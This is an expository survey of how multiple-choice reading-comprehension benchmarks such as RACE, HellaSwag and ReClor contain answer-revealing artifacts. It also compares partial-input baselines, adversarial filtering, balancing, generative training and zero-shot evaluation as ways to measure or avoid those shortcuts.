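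| D | Plausible in itself, with no support in the passage | Negotiating extradition agreements for drug traffickers |

B and C both use material from the passage, which makes matching words less useful. D is meant to attract people who rely on general knowledge. Under the writing guidelines, the options should also be similar in length and either all phrased alike or all phrased differently, so that none stands out.

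Berzak and colleagues then tried the questions on 96 people per article. Each person guessed the answer from the question and options, read the paragraph and answered again. The writers revisited any question that more than 60% of people guessed correctly before reading or that fewer than half answered correctly afterwards. They also revised distractors that attracted more than 30% of readers.

The result was a test with fewer clues and a clearer key.

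| | RACE | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, full input | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| RoBERTa-large, no passage | 47.1% | 37.2% |
| RoBERTa-large, options only | 40.0% | 34.7% |
| RoBERTa-large, no question | 60.8% | 68.8% |
| Crowd workers, no passage | 39.3% | 31.9% |
| Questions that all three judges rejected | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Students in a laboratory | 84.7% | 95.3% |
| Ceiling from crowd judgments | 88.8% | 97.9% |

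RoBERTa-large scores within two points of the laboratory students on RACE but nine points behind them on OneStopQA. Its score is slightly higher on OneStopQA than on RACE, but the better answer key raised the students' score far more.

The drop from 47.1% to 37.2% without the passage probably overstates how much the questions improved, because the OneStopQA model had little data from which to learn the new writers' habits. It also trained on RACE, but it saw only about 290 different OneStopQA questions. The crowd workers' scores are better evidence, because they had almost no practice on either test. They guessed 7 points worse on OneStopQA than on RACE.

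Without the question, the model scores 8 points higher on OneStopQA than on RACE, because in OneStopQA the right answer always has support in the passage and one wrong option, D, never does. A test-taker can therefore skip the question, discard D, and look for the option that the passage best supports.

Berzak and colleagues also marked the words in each paragraph that contain the answer. When they removed those words, RoBERTa-large's score fell from 86.0% to 41.1%, four points above its score with no passage. The rest of the paragraph barely helped the model, which is the result a reading test should give. When they kept only the marked words, the model scored 87.3%.

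People's correct guesses also overlapped with the model's only about as much as chance would predict. On RACE, both were right without the passage on 18% of questions, close to the $0.471 \times 0.393$, or about 18.5%, expected if their successes were independent. On OneStopQA the overlap was 12%, again what independence would give. Berzak and colleagues suspect that the model uses statistical patterns that people can't easily see. The volunteers in the experiment by Liusie and colleagues did agree with the model, but only on the most and least guessable questions, and the agreement may be weak in between. So a trial on people won't catch every question that a classifier can guess.

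### Filtering with a model

Another approach, adversarial filtering, uses a model to find weak questions while the dataset is being built. In SWAG (2018), the task is to choose which of four endings should follow a sentence describing a scene in a video. SWAG used a language model to write a large pool of wrong endings for each item. It then trained classifiers on part of the data, ran them on the rest, and replaced the wrong endings that they easily rejected with others from the pool. It repeated this until the classifiers did badly. Some later datasets leave out the items that a model answers easily.

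BERT solved most of SWAG within months. The team that built SWAG then made HellaSwag, filtering its questions to be hard for BERT. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe what followed as an arms race, in which stronger models lead to harsher filtering, which leads to stronger models. For several filtered datasets, they list the first published score and a later one.

| Dataset | Early score | Later score |
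|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 59% | 86% |
| HellaSwag | 47% | 93% |
| ReCoRD | 47% | 94% |
| αNLI | 69% | 92% |
| WinoGrande | 79% | 90% |

The early scores are distorted in the same way as those on ReClor's HARD set. HellaSwag's 47% is the score of BERT, the model used to choose its endings, so it reflects the filter more than how well models understood everyday events in 2019.

The later scores are harder to interpret. Schwartz and Stanovsky take them as evidence that bigger models keep finding smaller clues, but scores would also rise if the models had simply become better at the task. Without partial-input baselines for the later models, the scores don't distinguish between the two explanations.

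### Balancing too little or too much

Balancing a dataset means removing the statistical link between features of the input and the right answer. This can be done by filtering items out or by adding new ones. VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images, adds items by pairing each question, such as "Who is wearing glasses?", with a second image for which the answer is different.

Schwartz and Stanovsky object that nobody knows where to stop balancing. Balancing single words leaves clues in pairs of words, as their "very good" example showed. To show the danger of balancing too much, they use XOR, a function that gives 1 if two binary digits differ and 0 if they are the same.

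| Input | Label in the original data | Label in the added copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | 1 |

The original four examples are already balanced for single digits. Each digit in each position appears once with label 0 and once with label 1, yet a model can still learn the rule from the pairs. Balancing the pairs as well requires adding the last column, but then every input appears with both labels and a model has nothing to learn. Balancing every combination of words in a text dataset has the same effect. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether there is a useful degree of balancing between the extremes, and they doubt that an algorithm could find it.

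For a reading test, though, XOR seems more like an example to follow than a warning. If the first digit stands for the passage and the second for an option, the answer depends on both and neither gives it alone. A test-maker can therefore aim to balance everything within the question and options while preserving their link to the passage. Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments do this. Filtering with a model that also sees the passage does not, because it can remove questions that the model got right by reading.

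Kawabata and Sugawara came close to this design with follow-up questions about the reasons behind ReClor's answers. Workers wrote a reason for accepting or rejecting each of a question's four options. Those four reasons became the options for every follow-up to that question, with a different one correct each time. A model that looks only at the options and always picks the same one will usually get just one of those follow-ups right.

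Models fine-tuned on ReClor scored little better than the 25% chance rate on these follow-ups. The best model, Flan-UL2, given only an instruction, scored 65.7%, and the workers' majority vote was 16.9 points higher. Kawabata and Sugawara suggest that the fine-tuned models relied on superficial features of ReClor's options. The follow-ups are also an unfamiliar kind of question, which may explain part of the failure. The design doesn't balance the link between question and options, so some follow-ups may be answerable by matching words between the two.

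Balancing can help in training too. Wang, Jian and Yang had GPT-4 rewrite ReClor passages so that one of the wrong options became right. Also training LLaMA3-8B on these rewritten items raised its score by about 5 points on HARD and 1 on EASY, which is consistent with the model relying less on the options alone. The older LLaMA2-7B gained 4 to 5 points on both, which looks more like the ordinary benefit of extra training data.

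Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some artifacts and can make models generalise better, but they object to treating it as a cure. One alternative they propose is to stop fine-tuning on large labelled datasets wherever models already score close to people.

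## Running a model zero-shot, and why it can avoid learned artifacts

Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend zero-shot and few-shot testing because a model that sees few or none of a dataset's labelled questions can't learn most of the patterns its writers left behind. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) had already made a similar argument in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model from OpenAI. They tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets without fine-tuning it on any of them.

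### Why the answer key matters

According to Brown and colleagues, the more capacity a model has and the narrower its training data, the more likely it is to exploit accidental patterns. Fine-tuning combines a very large model with a narrow dataset, so a human-level score may overstate how well the model does the underlying task. Brown and colleagues relied on earlier work for this point, including studies by Gururangan and colleagues and by Niven and Kao, and did not test it themselves.

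For RACE, the argument works like this:

1. The people who write a dataset leave patterns in it, such as the invented Jenny rule.
2. Such a pattern helps a test-taker only if they know that options with the pattern tend to be wrong.
3. Fine-tuning on the answer key teaches a model this.
4. A zero-shot model's weights never change in response to RACE's answer key, so it can't learn the rule from RACE.

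If the argument is right, the artifacts can stay in the test, because a zero-shot model hasn't learned which answers they indicate. This is an advantage over filtering and balancing, which require someone to find the artifacts first.

A zero-shot model can still pick up patterns that occur very broadly in its pretraining text, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. But GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia, while all the passages in RACE total about nine million words, so a habit peculiar to Chinese exam writers would have almost no effect on it.

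Step 4 is also less certain for recent models than for GPT-3. Developers often train a language model further on many kinds of questions and instructions before releasing it. If those include exam questions from other sources, the model may learn patterns that exam writers share. The training data may also include RACE itself, in which case the test isn't zero-shot.

The ReClor scores in the previous section support the argument, since the score gap between guessable and other questions was much smaller for GPT-3.5 than for the fine-tuned classifiers.

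Brown and colleagues also think that testing with one example, or sometimes none, is the fairest way to compare a model with people, because people usually get a task as an instruction and perhaps a demonstration. But they accept that an instruction alone can be unfairly hard to follow. For example, someone asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" may not know what the table should contain.

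### Preferences before and after fine-tuning

If artifacts come from a dataset's labels, a model's odd preferences for certain options should change when it trains on those labels. Lin and colleagues tested this by computing interference scores for 1,000 random options from other RACE questions, before and after fine-tuning a pretrained model.

| | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | ALBERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
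| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 31.5% | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 61.3% | 74.3% | 70.2% |
| How often an irrelevant option wins, before | 5.2% | 35.5% | 14.8% |
| How often an irrelevant option wins, after | 7.1% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Correlation between preferences before and after | −0.023 | −0.021 | −0.013 |

A correlation near zero means that a model's preferences among irrelevant options before fine-tuning do not predict its preferences afterwards. The later preferences must therefore come from training on RACE.

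The "before" models had an untrained final layer, which weakens this comparison. But Lin and colleagues also tested versions in which they had trained only that layer and left the encoder unchanged. These versions' preferences correlated only weakly with those of the fully fine-tuned models (0.07 for BERT, 0.09 for RoBERTa and 0.23 for ALBERT). Most of the final preferences therefore seem to arise when training changes the encoder.

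The experiment supports step 3 of the argument better than step 4. The models without fine-tuning scored close to chance, so their preferences are weak evidence of how a capable model would answer zero-shot.

### A zero-shot model that still relied on shared words

In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) repeat the explanation that artifacts come from large capacity combined with narrow data. They tested how far prompting a model instead of fine-tuning it solves the problem, using a 530-billion-parameter model built by Microsoft and NVIDIA.

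They used HANS, a dataset built to catch models that rely on shared words to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, every word of "The judge thanked the pilot" also appears in "The pilot thanked the judge", but neither follows from the other. The items come from templates covering 30 grammatical constructions. They use simple vocabulary so that a model can't fail for lack of knowledge. Random guessing scores 50%.

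| | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 54.8% | 49.9% | 49.8% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion parameters) | 51.6% | 60.0% | 73.2% |

The larger model scored barely above chance zero-shot. Smith and colleagues had not fine-tuned their model on sentence pairs, but they still concluded that very large models rely by default on shared words and word sequences. Avoiding a dataset's labels therefore doesn't prevent every shortcut. On a reading test, the equivalent would be choosing an option because its words appear in the passage.

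The poor zero-shot score also reflects difficulty with the answer format and a bias towards one answer, not just word matching. Without examples, the model gave only about 70% of its probability to the two permitted answers, "True" and "False", and it strongly favoured one of them whatever the sentences were. Two examples raised that share to 100% and reduced the bias.

### Training a model to account for the whole question

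Other researchers try to prevent shortcuts by changing what a model learns to predict. The classifiers described earlier are *discriminative*, meaning they learn the probability of an answer given the passage and question. As their loss formula showed, they learn little more from a question once a single clue gives away the answer.

Lewis and Fan (2019), in *Generative Question Answering*, trained a model to predict the question as well. For a passage $c$, an answer $a$ and question words $q_1, q_2, \dots$, the loss is

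$$L = -\log p(a \mid c) - \sum_t \log p(q_t \mid a, c, q_1, \dots, q_{t-1})$$

The first term measures how well the model predicts the answer from the passage alone. The sum measures how well it predicts each word of the question, given the passage, the answer and the words before it. To answer a question, the model picks the candidate answer that makes the question and answer together most probable.

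Their example is the question "What colour is the grass?" about a picture. A discriminative model can answer "green" without using the picture. A generative model has to predict the question's words, including "grass", from the picture and the answer "green". Even when the answer is obvious, its loss on those words stays high until it connects them to the picture.

Lewis and Fan tested this on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in the passage. They made training sets of about 1,000 questions in which the passage contained only one phrase of the right type. If a question asked for a date, for example, a model could learn to pick the only date in the passage. The test passages contained several phrases of the right type. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

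| | Numbers | Dates | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picking the first phrase of the right type | 29.4% | 34.6% | 26.4% |
| BiDAF (discriminative) | 33.0% | 35.4% | 30.1% |
| QANet (discriminative) | 32.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| Lewis and Fan's generative model | 58.5% | 64.7% | 53.1% |

The discriminative models did little better than a rule that ignores the question, while the generative model clearly learned to use the question. On ordinary SQuAD questions, the generative model scored 77.1%, slightly below the best discriminative models of the time, so its advantage was that it resisted the bias.

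Generative training doesn't remove every shortcut. For the Mina item, a question about a sister is unlikely if the answer is David, with or without the passage, so a generative model could rule out David too.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, found a similar advantage on other tasks, including CivilComments, where a model classifies online comments as toxic or not. Mentions of certain groups of people can act as a shortcut, so researchers also report accuracy on the group of comments where a model does worst. Li and colleagues gave each label its own marker at the start of a comment and trained a language model to predict the text that followed. A new comment gets the label whose marker makes its text most probable under the model.

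| What the model learned to predict | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| The label, given the text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The text, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The text, given the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Predicting the text from the label raised accuracy on the worst group by 26 points but lowered average accuracy by 12 points. The middle row is more relevant to zero-shot testing because the model in that row was trained similarly to an ordinary language model, by predicting text with no label in front of it. This training made no difference to the shortcut.

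GPT-3's being a "generative" model is therefore not a good reason to infer that it resists shortcuts. The zero-shot argument depends on a model not training on the task at all, so it differs from the generative argument, which depends on how a model trains on the task. Lewis and Fan's model and the models in this table all trained on the task's labelled examples. A language model answering a question also works in the discriminative direction, from question to answer, as Li and colleagues point out in their conclusion. The middle row isn't decisive either, since those models learned from one small dataset and had no broad pretraining.

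### Getting an answer by comparing probabilities

A fine-tuned classifier gives each option a score, but a language model only predicts text, so researchers need a way to turn its predictions into a choice. The oldest method measures how probable each option is as a continuation of the prompt. For RACE, Smith and colleagues used a prompt with the passage after "Article:", the question after "Question:", and then "Answer:". They scored each option separately, without including the others in the prompt.

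The probability of an option is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer options tend to lose. Suppose one option has four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each and another has eight tokens with 0.6 each. The first has a probability of $0.5^4$, about 0.063, and the second $0.6^8$, about 0.017. The first wins, although the model gave each token of the second a higher probability. Adding the logarithms of the token probabilities gives the same ranking as multiplying the probabilities, but averaging the logarithms reverses it. Some papers still use the sum, including *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), which does so on eight multiple-choice benchmarks.

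Common phrases also have an advantage, whatever the question. For most datasets Brown and colleagues used the average per token, but for RACE and two others they divided by how probable the option is without the passage and question:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{P(a \mid \text{passage, question, "Answer:"})}{P(a \mid \text{"Answer:"})}$$

Suppose the option "money" has a probability of 0.06 after the passage and question, and 0.03 after "Answer:" alone. Its score is the ratio of the two, 2. If the option "postage" has probabilities of 0.04 and 0.001, its score is 40, so the model picks it even though it is less probable in context. This correction may remove a real shortcut. Zotos and colleagues found that on some exams the subject of the right option tends to be more common in outside text, which would help a model that favours common phrases.

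The ratio also has a link to generative training. If "Answer:" carries no information, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(a \mid c)}{P(a)} = \frac{P(c \mid a)}{P(c)}$$

where $c$ now stands for the passage and question together. Because $P(c)$ is the same for every option, choosing the highest ratio amounts to choosing the option that makes the passage and question most probable. That is the same rule Li and colleagues use when the labels are equally common. GPT-3 never trained on that objective, however, and its estimated probabilities need not obey Bayes' rule exactly.

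Brown and colleagues chose the ratio for RACE because it scored better on the development questions. Using the answer key to choose between two formulas can raise a zero-shot score a little, but it can't teach the model exam writers' habits.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes another distortion, in which different wordings of the same answer split its probability. If the right option is "computer", the model may give much of its probability to "PC", which is not on the list. Suppose it gives "PC" 0.30, "computer" 0.15 and the wrong option "telephone" 0.20. "Telephone" wins, although the two words for the right answer together have a probability of 0.45. To correct for this, Holtzman and colleagues divide each option's probability by its usual probability in that kind of task, much as GPT-3's ratio does. If "PC" takes the same share from "computer"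 with and without the question, the effect cancels out. This scoring improved results consistently across GPT-2 and GPT-3 models.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition can't affect the answer if the total probability of everything outside the list is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. If "computer" has a probability of 0.60 and "telephone" has 0.10, all the other wordings share 0.30. Even if every one of them meant "telephone", its total would be 0.40, and "computer" would still win. RACE options are often whole clauses, and a model that can't see them will spread its probability over a huge number of other phrasings, so the guarantee will rarely hold for RACE under this method.

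### Choosing a letter or reasoning first

Newer evaluations usually put all the options in the prompt and ask for a letter or number. Alhazmi and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs Struggle with Abstract Meaning Comprehension More Than Expected*, prefer this method because rare words and differences in length can skew the probabilities of full options. Letters are all about the same length and don't compete with other wordings of the same answer. The model can also compare the options, which the classifiers that Lin and colleagues tested could not. This lets it handle an option like "A, B and C", but also makes it easier to eliminate options.

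The order of the options can distort zero-shot scores. Suppose a model knows the answer to 70% of the questions and always chooses A on the rest. If A is right for a quarter of those, the model scores 77.5%. If A is right for 40% of them, it scores 82%, though it reads no better. A strong preference for A could also make the model miss questions it would otherwise get right. Smith and colleagues found a bias towards one answer on HANS, which shows that a model can have such preferences before it has seen any examples. Researchers can measure the effect by asking each question several times with the options in different orders.

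A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, but this didn't always help when Khan and colleagues compared it with answering directly. On AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems, reasoning first lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 80.3% to 67.7%. On OpenbookQA, which covers school science, it raised the score from 79.4% to 87.2%, and a prompt that also assigned the model a role reached 94.4%. All of these scores are zero-shot, so the 15-point difference on OpenbookQA came from the prompt alone. Longer replies also give the program that looks for the answer letter more chances to pick up the wrong one, though the scores don't show how often that happened.

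### Zero-shot scores on RACE

When Brown and colleagues made their case for zero-shot testing, GPT-3 was far behind fine-tuned models on RACE.

| | How the model took the test | Middle school | High school |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, Si and colleagues (2019) | Fine-tuned on the options only | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| Ensemble of *Megatron-LM* models (2019) | Fine-tuned | 93.1% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Zero-shot | 58.4% | 45.5% |
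| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | Zero-shot | – | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Zero-shot | 94.7% | 92.3% |

On the high-school questions, GPT-3 given the passage, question and options scored about the same as a BERT model trained on the options alone. The BERT result shows how much a fine-tuned model can gain from a dataset's labels without the passage or question. Artifacts may not explain the whole 44.5-point gap between GPT-3 and the *Megatron-LM* ensemble, because GPT-3 was also weaker at reading comprehension than later models and was not shown the options side by side.

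The prompt format probably accounts for some of GPT-3's low score. DeepMind's Gopher, a model of the same generation, scored 71.6% on the high-school questions with a few examples in its prompt. Smith and colleagues note that Gopher used a different prompt format from GPT-3 and their own model, whose scores barely changed with added examples. The models also differ in other ways, so it is unclear how much the format contributed.

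GPT-4o's scores in Khan and colleagues' 2026 evaluation are slightly higher than the fine-tuned ensemble's. This makes it much harder to explain a score above 90% by the habits of RACE's exam writers. GPT-4o is two years old, and stronger models have replaced it.

### Tests where a fine-tuned classifier still leads

Alhazmi and Jiang report an exception on ReCAM, a set of news passages, each with a short summary that is missing one word. The model chooses the word from five abstract options, so random guessing scores 20%.

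| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, zero-shot | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, zero-shot | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, two examples | 72.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, two examples | 73.6% |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 64.5% |
| ELECTRA-large, fine-tuned | 85.9% |
| ELECTRA-large with an added attention layer, fine-tuned | 90.0% |

Alhazmi and Jiang conclude that fine-tuned models such as BERT and RoBERTa understand abstract words better than large language models. Their results support this for ELECTRA but not for RoBERTa, which did no better than GPT-4o. The large language models also date from 2024 and had to answer with a single number and no reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored at chance, which suggests that the format gave it trouble, since a model that could follow the task at all should have beaten random guessing.

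The ELECTRA models' lead may also depend on learning how the summaries are written. One summary reads "Abenomics: The … and the risks", with "objectives" and "chances" among the options. The answer key gives "objectives", but "chances" also fits. Unlike a zero-shot model, a model trained on more than 3,000 such items can learn which kind of word the writers tend to choose. Adding two examples to the prompt raised the scores of GPT-4o mini and Gemma by 6 to 9 points, so the zero-shot models lacked some information about the task that examples could supply. A partial-input baseline would help show how much of ELECTRA's lead comes from reading.

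The cleanest comparison tests one model on the same items before and after fine-tuning. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this with Latxa, a 70-billion-parameter model, which it used to rate the quality of texts. When the fine-tuning data came from a different domain, zero-shot use was the better choice, because fine-tuning improved the ratings on some stylistic qualities but made them worse on most others, especially where judging required knowledge or reasoning. This result fits the idea that fine-tuning ties a model to its training data, though rating texts is a different task from answering questions about a passage.

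### Clues in the examples

GPT-4o's score on ReClor came from a prompt with three solved questions. A few examples can't teach a model subtle artifacts, which stand out from chance only after many occurrences. But a few examples can contain cruder clues.

Smith and colleagues found that on HANS, the more examples with a particular label they put in the prompt, the more often the model gave that label to the test item. The order of the examples also mattered, and the model did best when the labels were mixed. They could use the effect to counteract the model's bias. When both examples in a two-example prompt had the label the model tended to neglect, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73%.

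Smith and colleagues found that adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy substantially when the examples could include items with the same grammatical construction as the test item. When they excluded such items, adding examples tended to lower accuracy, especially in weaker models. They take this as evidence that learning from a prompt, like fine-tuning, needs examples that match the test, so prompting doesn't automatically solve the problem of narrow data.

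Examples can mislead a model even when every answer in them is right. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one of the winning tasks, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10 is a bad one, even if the person happens to win. In all the examples in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose, so a model could answer them correctly by checking only whether the person won. In the final question, a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. Human checkers agreed with the intended answers on every item they saw, but larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones.

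Another winning task fills the prompt with arithmetic problems, most of which have the same answer as the final problem. The last example before the final problem has a different answer, so a model that copies the most recent answer gets the final problem wrong. In both tasks the artifact is in the prompt, so a model can pick it up without any change to its weights.

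## Testing a zero-shot score for remaining shortcuts

A zero-shot model can still take shortcuts that don't depend on the answer key, such as ruling out David as a sister's name. It may also have been trained on an exam website that included the whole question and its answer. Researchers test for knowledge-based shortcuts by removing text from the prompt, and for remembered answers by checking the model's training data.

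### Scores from the options alone

The simplest check is to remove the passage and question and ask the model to choose from the answer options alone. This takes little work because, unlike with a classifier, it doesn't require training a second model. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tried it with four open models on three tests without passages: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 academic subjects) and HellaSwag. They compared each score with the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer letter, which is about 25% with four options.

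The models beat that baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. The largest margin was 33 points, by LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5% without the text that the endings were supposed to follow. Larger models tended to score higher. These prompts were few-shot, with 5 to 25 solved examples that could have given the models some indication of which options to prefer.

Newer models also do well without examples. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and Super GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. The zero-shot prompts allowed any strategy. Every model scored well above chance when shown only the options, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

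The closest evidence for reading tests comes from *No Question, No Passage, No Problem*, a 2025 workshop paper. It reports zero-shot tests of closed models (models whose weights aren't released) on five reading benchmarks, with the passage and question removed. The models consistently beat the majority baseline, so the answer options contain information that a model can use without training on the answer key.

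An options-only score will usually understate how well a model can do on a reading test without the passage, because the question can help too, as it did for the classifiers trained on RACE++. A prompt with the question and options but no passage is therefore a more useful baseline, and the options-only prompt helps show how much of that baseline score comes from the options alone.

### Memory, single options and the missing question

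Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger tested three explanations for the options-only scores, including that the models had memorised the tests. To check for memorisation, they kept the question but replaced all four options with the right answer. For the Mina item, every option would read "Emma", so a model could name B reliably only if it remembered the letter. They also tried blank options and no options at all. These prompts beat the majority baseline only once, by a small margin.

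That is good evidence against exact memorisation, but a model that remembered the name Emma and not the letter B would also fail this test, yet still get the normal question right. Balepur and colleagues accept that a model trained on the test questions with the options in a different order would also go undetected.

Another explanation is that some options look right or wrong by themselves. The researchers showed the models one option at a time, without the question, and asked whether it was true or false. To make the result comparable with a four-way choice, they scored each question as follows:

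- If the model called every option false, it got 0.25, the value of a blind guess.
- If it called the right option false and some other option true, it got 0.
- If it called the right option and possibly others true, it got 1 divided by the number it called true.

A model that accepted both Emma and Sue would score a half. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse when given one option at a time than when given all the options together, so they seem to have gained something from comparing options, which the fine-tuned classifiers described earlier can't do. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time, which suggests that single endings contain clues. Part of the difference may come from the format, though, because a model that answers "true" too readily will score badly on single options however well it can tell them apart.

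The remaining explanation is that a model infers the question from the options. Balepur and colleagues had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. This method scored about as well as the plain options-only prompt on ARC and MMLU, and better for three of the four models on HellaSwag. Replacing the invented question with a random one from the test lowered the score in 11 of 12 cases, so the models were using their invented questions.

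They then read 50 of LLaMA's successes on ARC. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the invented question, and in 18 of those 43 (42%) the invented question meant the same as the real one. In the other 32 of the 50, LLaMA chose the right option without having recovered the question, so question inference explains only some of the success.

### What reasoning models write when the question is missing

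The 2025 study by Balepur, Desai and Rudinger looked more closely at how models guess, because its models could write out their reasoning. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy on the full questions in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and test, but in only 15 when the models saw just the options. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raised its options-only score slightly. If options-only success came mainly from a long search for hidden clues, more reasoning should have helped more.

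The researchers sorted 180 written explanations on ARC by strategy. Models recalled facts about the options, eliminated inaccurate ones, named properties that several options shared, and guessed what the question was. Some explanations relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, and these cues were more common in failures on ARC. When a model guessed the question and then picked the right option, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it picked a wrong option, the match rates were 9% and 13%.

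A model's written explanation may not show how it chose its answer, so the researchers ran three checks. The models mostly gave the same answer whether or not they wrote out their reasoning first. GPT-5 could predict the chosen answer from the explanation more than 90% of the time. When the researchers altered 42 ARC questions, for example by duplicating an option or making one nonsensical, the models always changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. These results make it less likely that the models invented their explanations, but a model could still pick an option for its style and then give plausible reasons for it.

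One of their examples shows how a small flaw in the options can decide the answer. The question asks which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers changed "car engine" to "gas stove", the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the question wrong.

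### Wrong answers that look wrong

HellaSwag is the clearest case where the options are at fault. Its makers took the right endings from human-written text and generated the wrong ones with OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had a language model check all 10,042 validation questions for flaws. The model flagged grammatical errors or typos in 24.1% of the right endings and in 68.6% of the sets of wrong endings. It rated the wrong endings utterly implausible in 85.1% of questions. In one wrong ending, the advice for improving the colour of a car seat is to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

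They then removed the context that the ending is supposed to continue. The table shows how often models chose the right ending with and without the context, and how often they chose the same ending both times.

| Model and method | With context | Without context | Same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, compares probabilities | 62% | 47% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, compares probabilities | 84% | 62% | 71% |
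| OLMo 2 32B, compares probabilities | 87% | 65% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, sees all options and picks one | 92% | 70% | 70% |
| OLMo 2 32B, sees all options and picks one | 86% | 50% | 50% |

Removing the context left 68% of the models' choices unchanged on average. Chizhov and colleagues overstate the result when they argue that the context contributes nothing to most questions. Removing it lowered the scores of the models in the table by 15 to 36 points, and a model can reach the same right answer by following the context or by ruling out nonsensical options. But on 18% of the questions, all ten models they tested chose the right answer without the context. Ten independent guessers would almost never all be right on the same question.

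Zero-shot testing offers little protection here. Language models learn to give ungrammatical or incoherent text a low probability, so comparing the probabilities of four endings picks out many of the generated ones, even if the model has never been trained on an answer key.

Averaging the probability per token corrects the penalty on long options described in the previous section, but on HellaSwag it can overcorrect and favor long endings. The words at the start of a text are the hardest to predict, so the average tends to rise with length. Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% when it wasn't.

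In the same check, Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, scored 49.8% on Winogrande without the question text, which is about chance for a two-option test. Winogrande's options are single words, which leaves little room for clues in the writing. On PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical knowledge, the model scored 77.1% without the question and 86.4% with it, so its full score may partly reflect shortcuts.

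### Artifact or inference

Researchers disagree about what a high options-only score means. The usual interpretation, which the HellaSwag results support, is that the options contain artifacts and the test is faulty. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger object that a model can also score high by recalling facts, eliminating options and reconstructing the question, as students with partial knowledge do. Liusie and colleagues also point out that real exam candidates could use general knowledge this way, but partly blame weak distractors for the high scores.

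*No Question, No Passage, No Problem* tests whether models use inference to answer reading tests from the options alone. In one experiment, the model discards distractors until one option remains. In the other, it invents a context that would justify an option. Accuracy in both was close to plain options-only accuracy, which the paper takes as a sign that the model is reasoning, not just exploiting artifacts.

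This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because two methods can have the same accuracy and get different questions right. When Balepur and colleagues compared question inference with the plain options-only prompt item by item, agreement averaged only 0.32, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Older models have also done poorly at elimination. In *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, Balepur, Palta and Rudinger found that GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Falcon always did worse on four commonsense and science datasets when they reasoned towards the wrong options than towards the right one.

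BenchMarker, the program that checks benchmarks for flaws, tries to separate the two cases. Three strong models answer each question from the options alone, then guess what the question was. If they choose the right option but their guess doesn't match the real question, Balepur and colleagues count the item as having a shortcut. For example, if a recycling question has the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, picking the can because it's the only drink is a shortcut, but working out that the question is about recycling isn't. GPT-5's judgments on this matched those of human annotators 82% of the time.

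That distinction makes sense for a science test but not for a reading test. A model that infers the recycling question and answers it has demonstrated knowledge of recycling, which is roughly what the science test is for. If a model is given four options about a girl and a letter, guesses that the story involves postage, and picks the likeliest plot, it has reasoned well without reading the story. People use a RACE score to judge whether a model can get information from a passage, so the score is inflated under either explanation.

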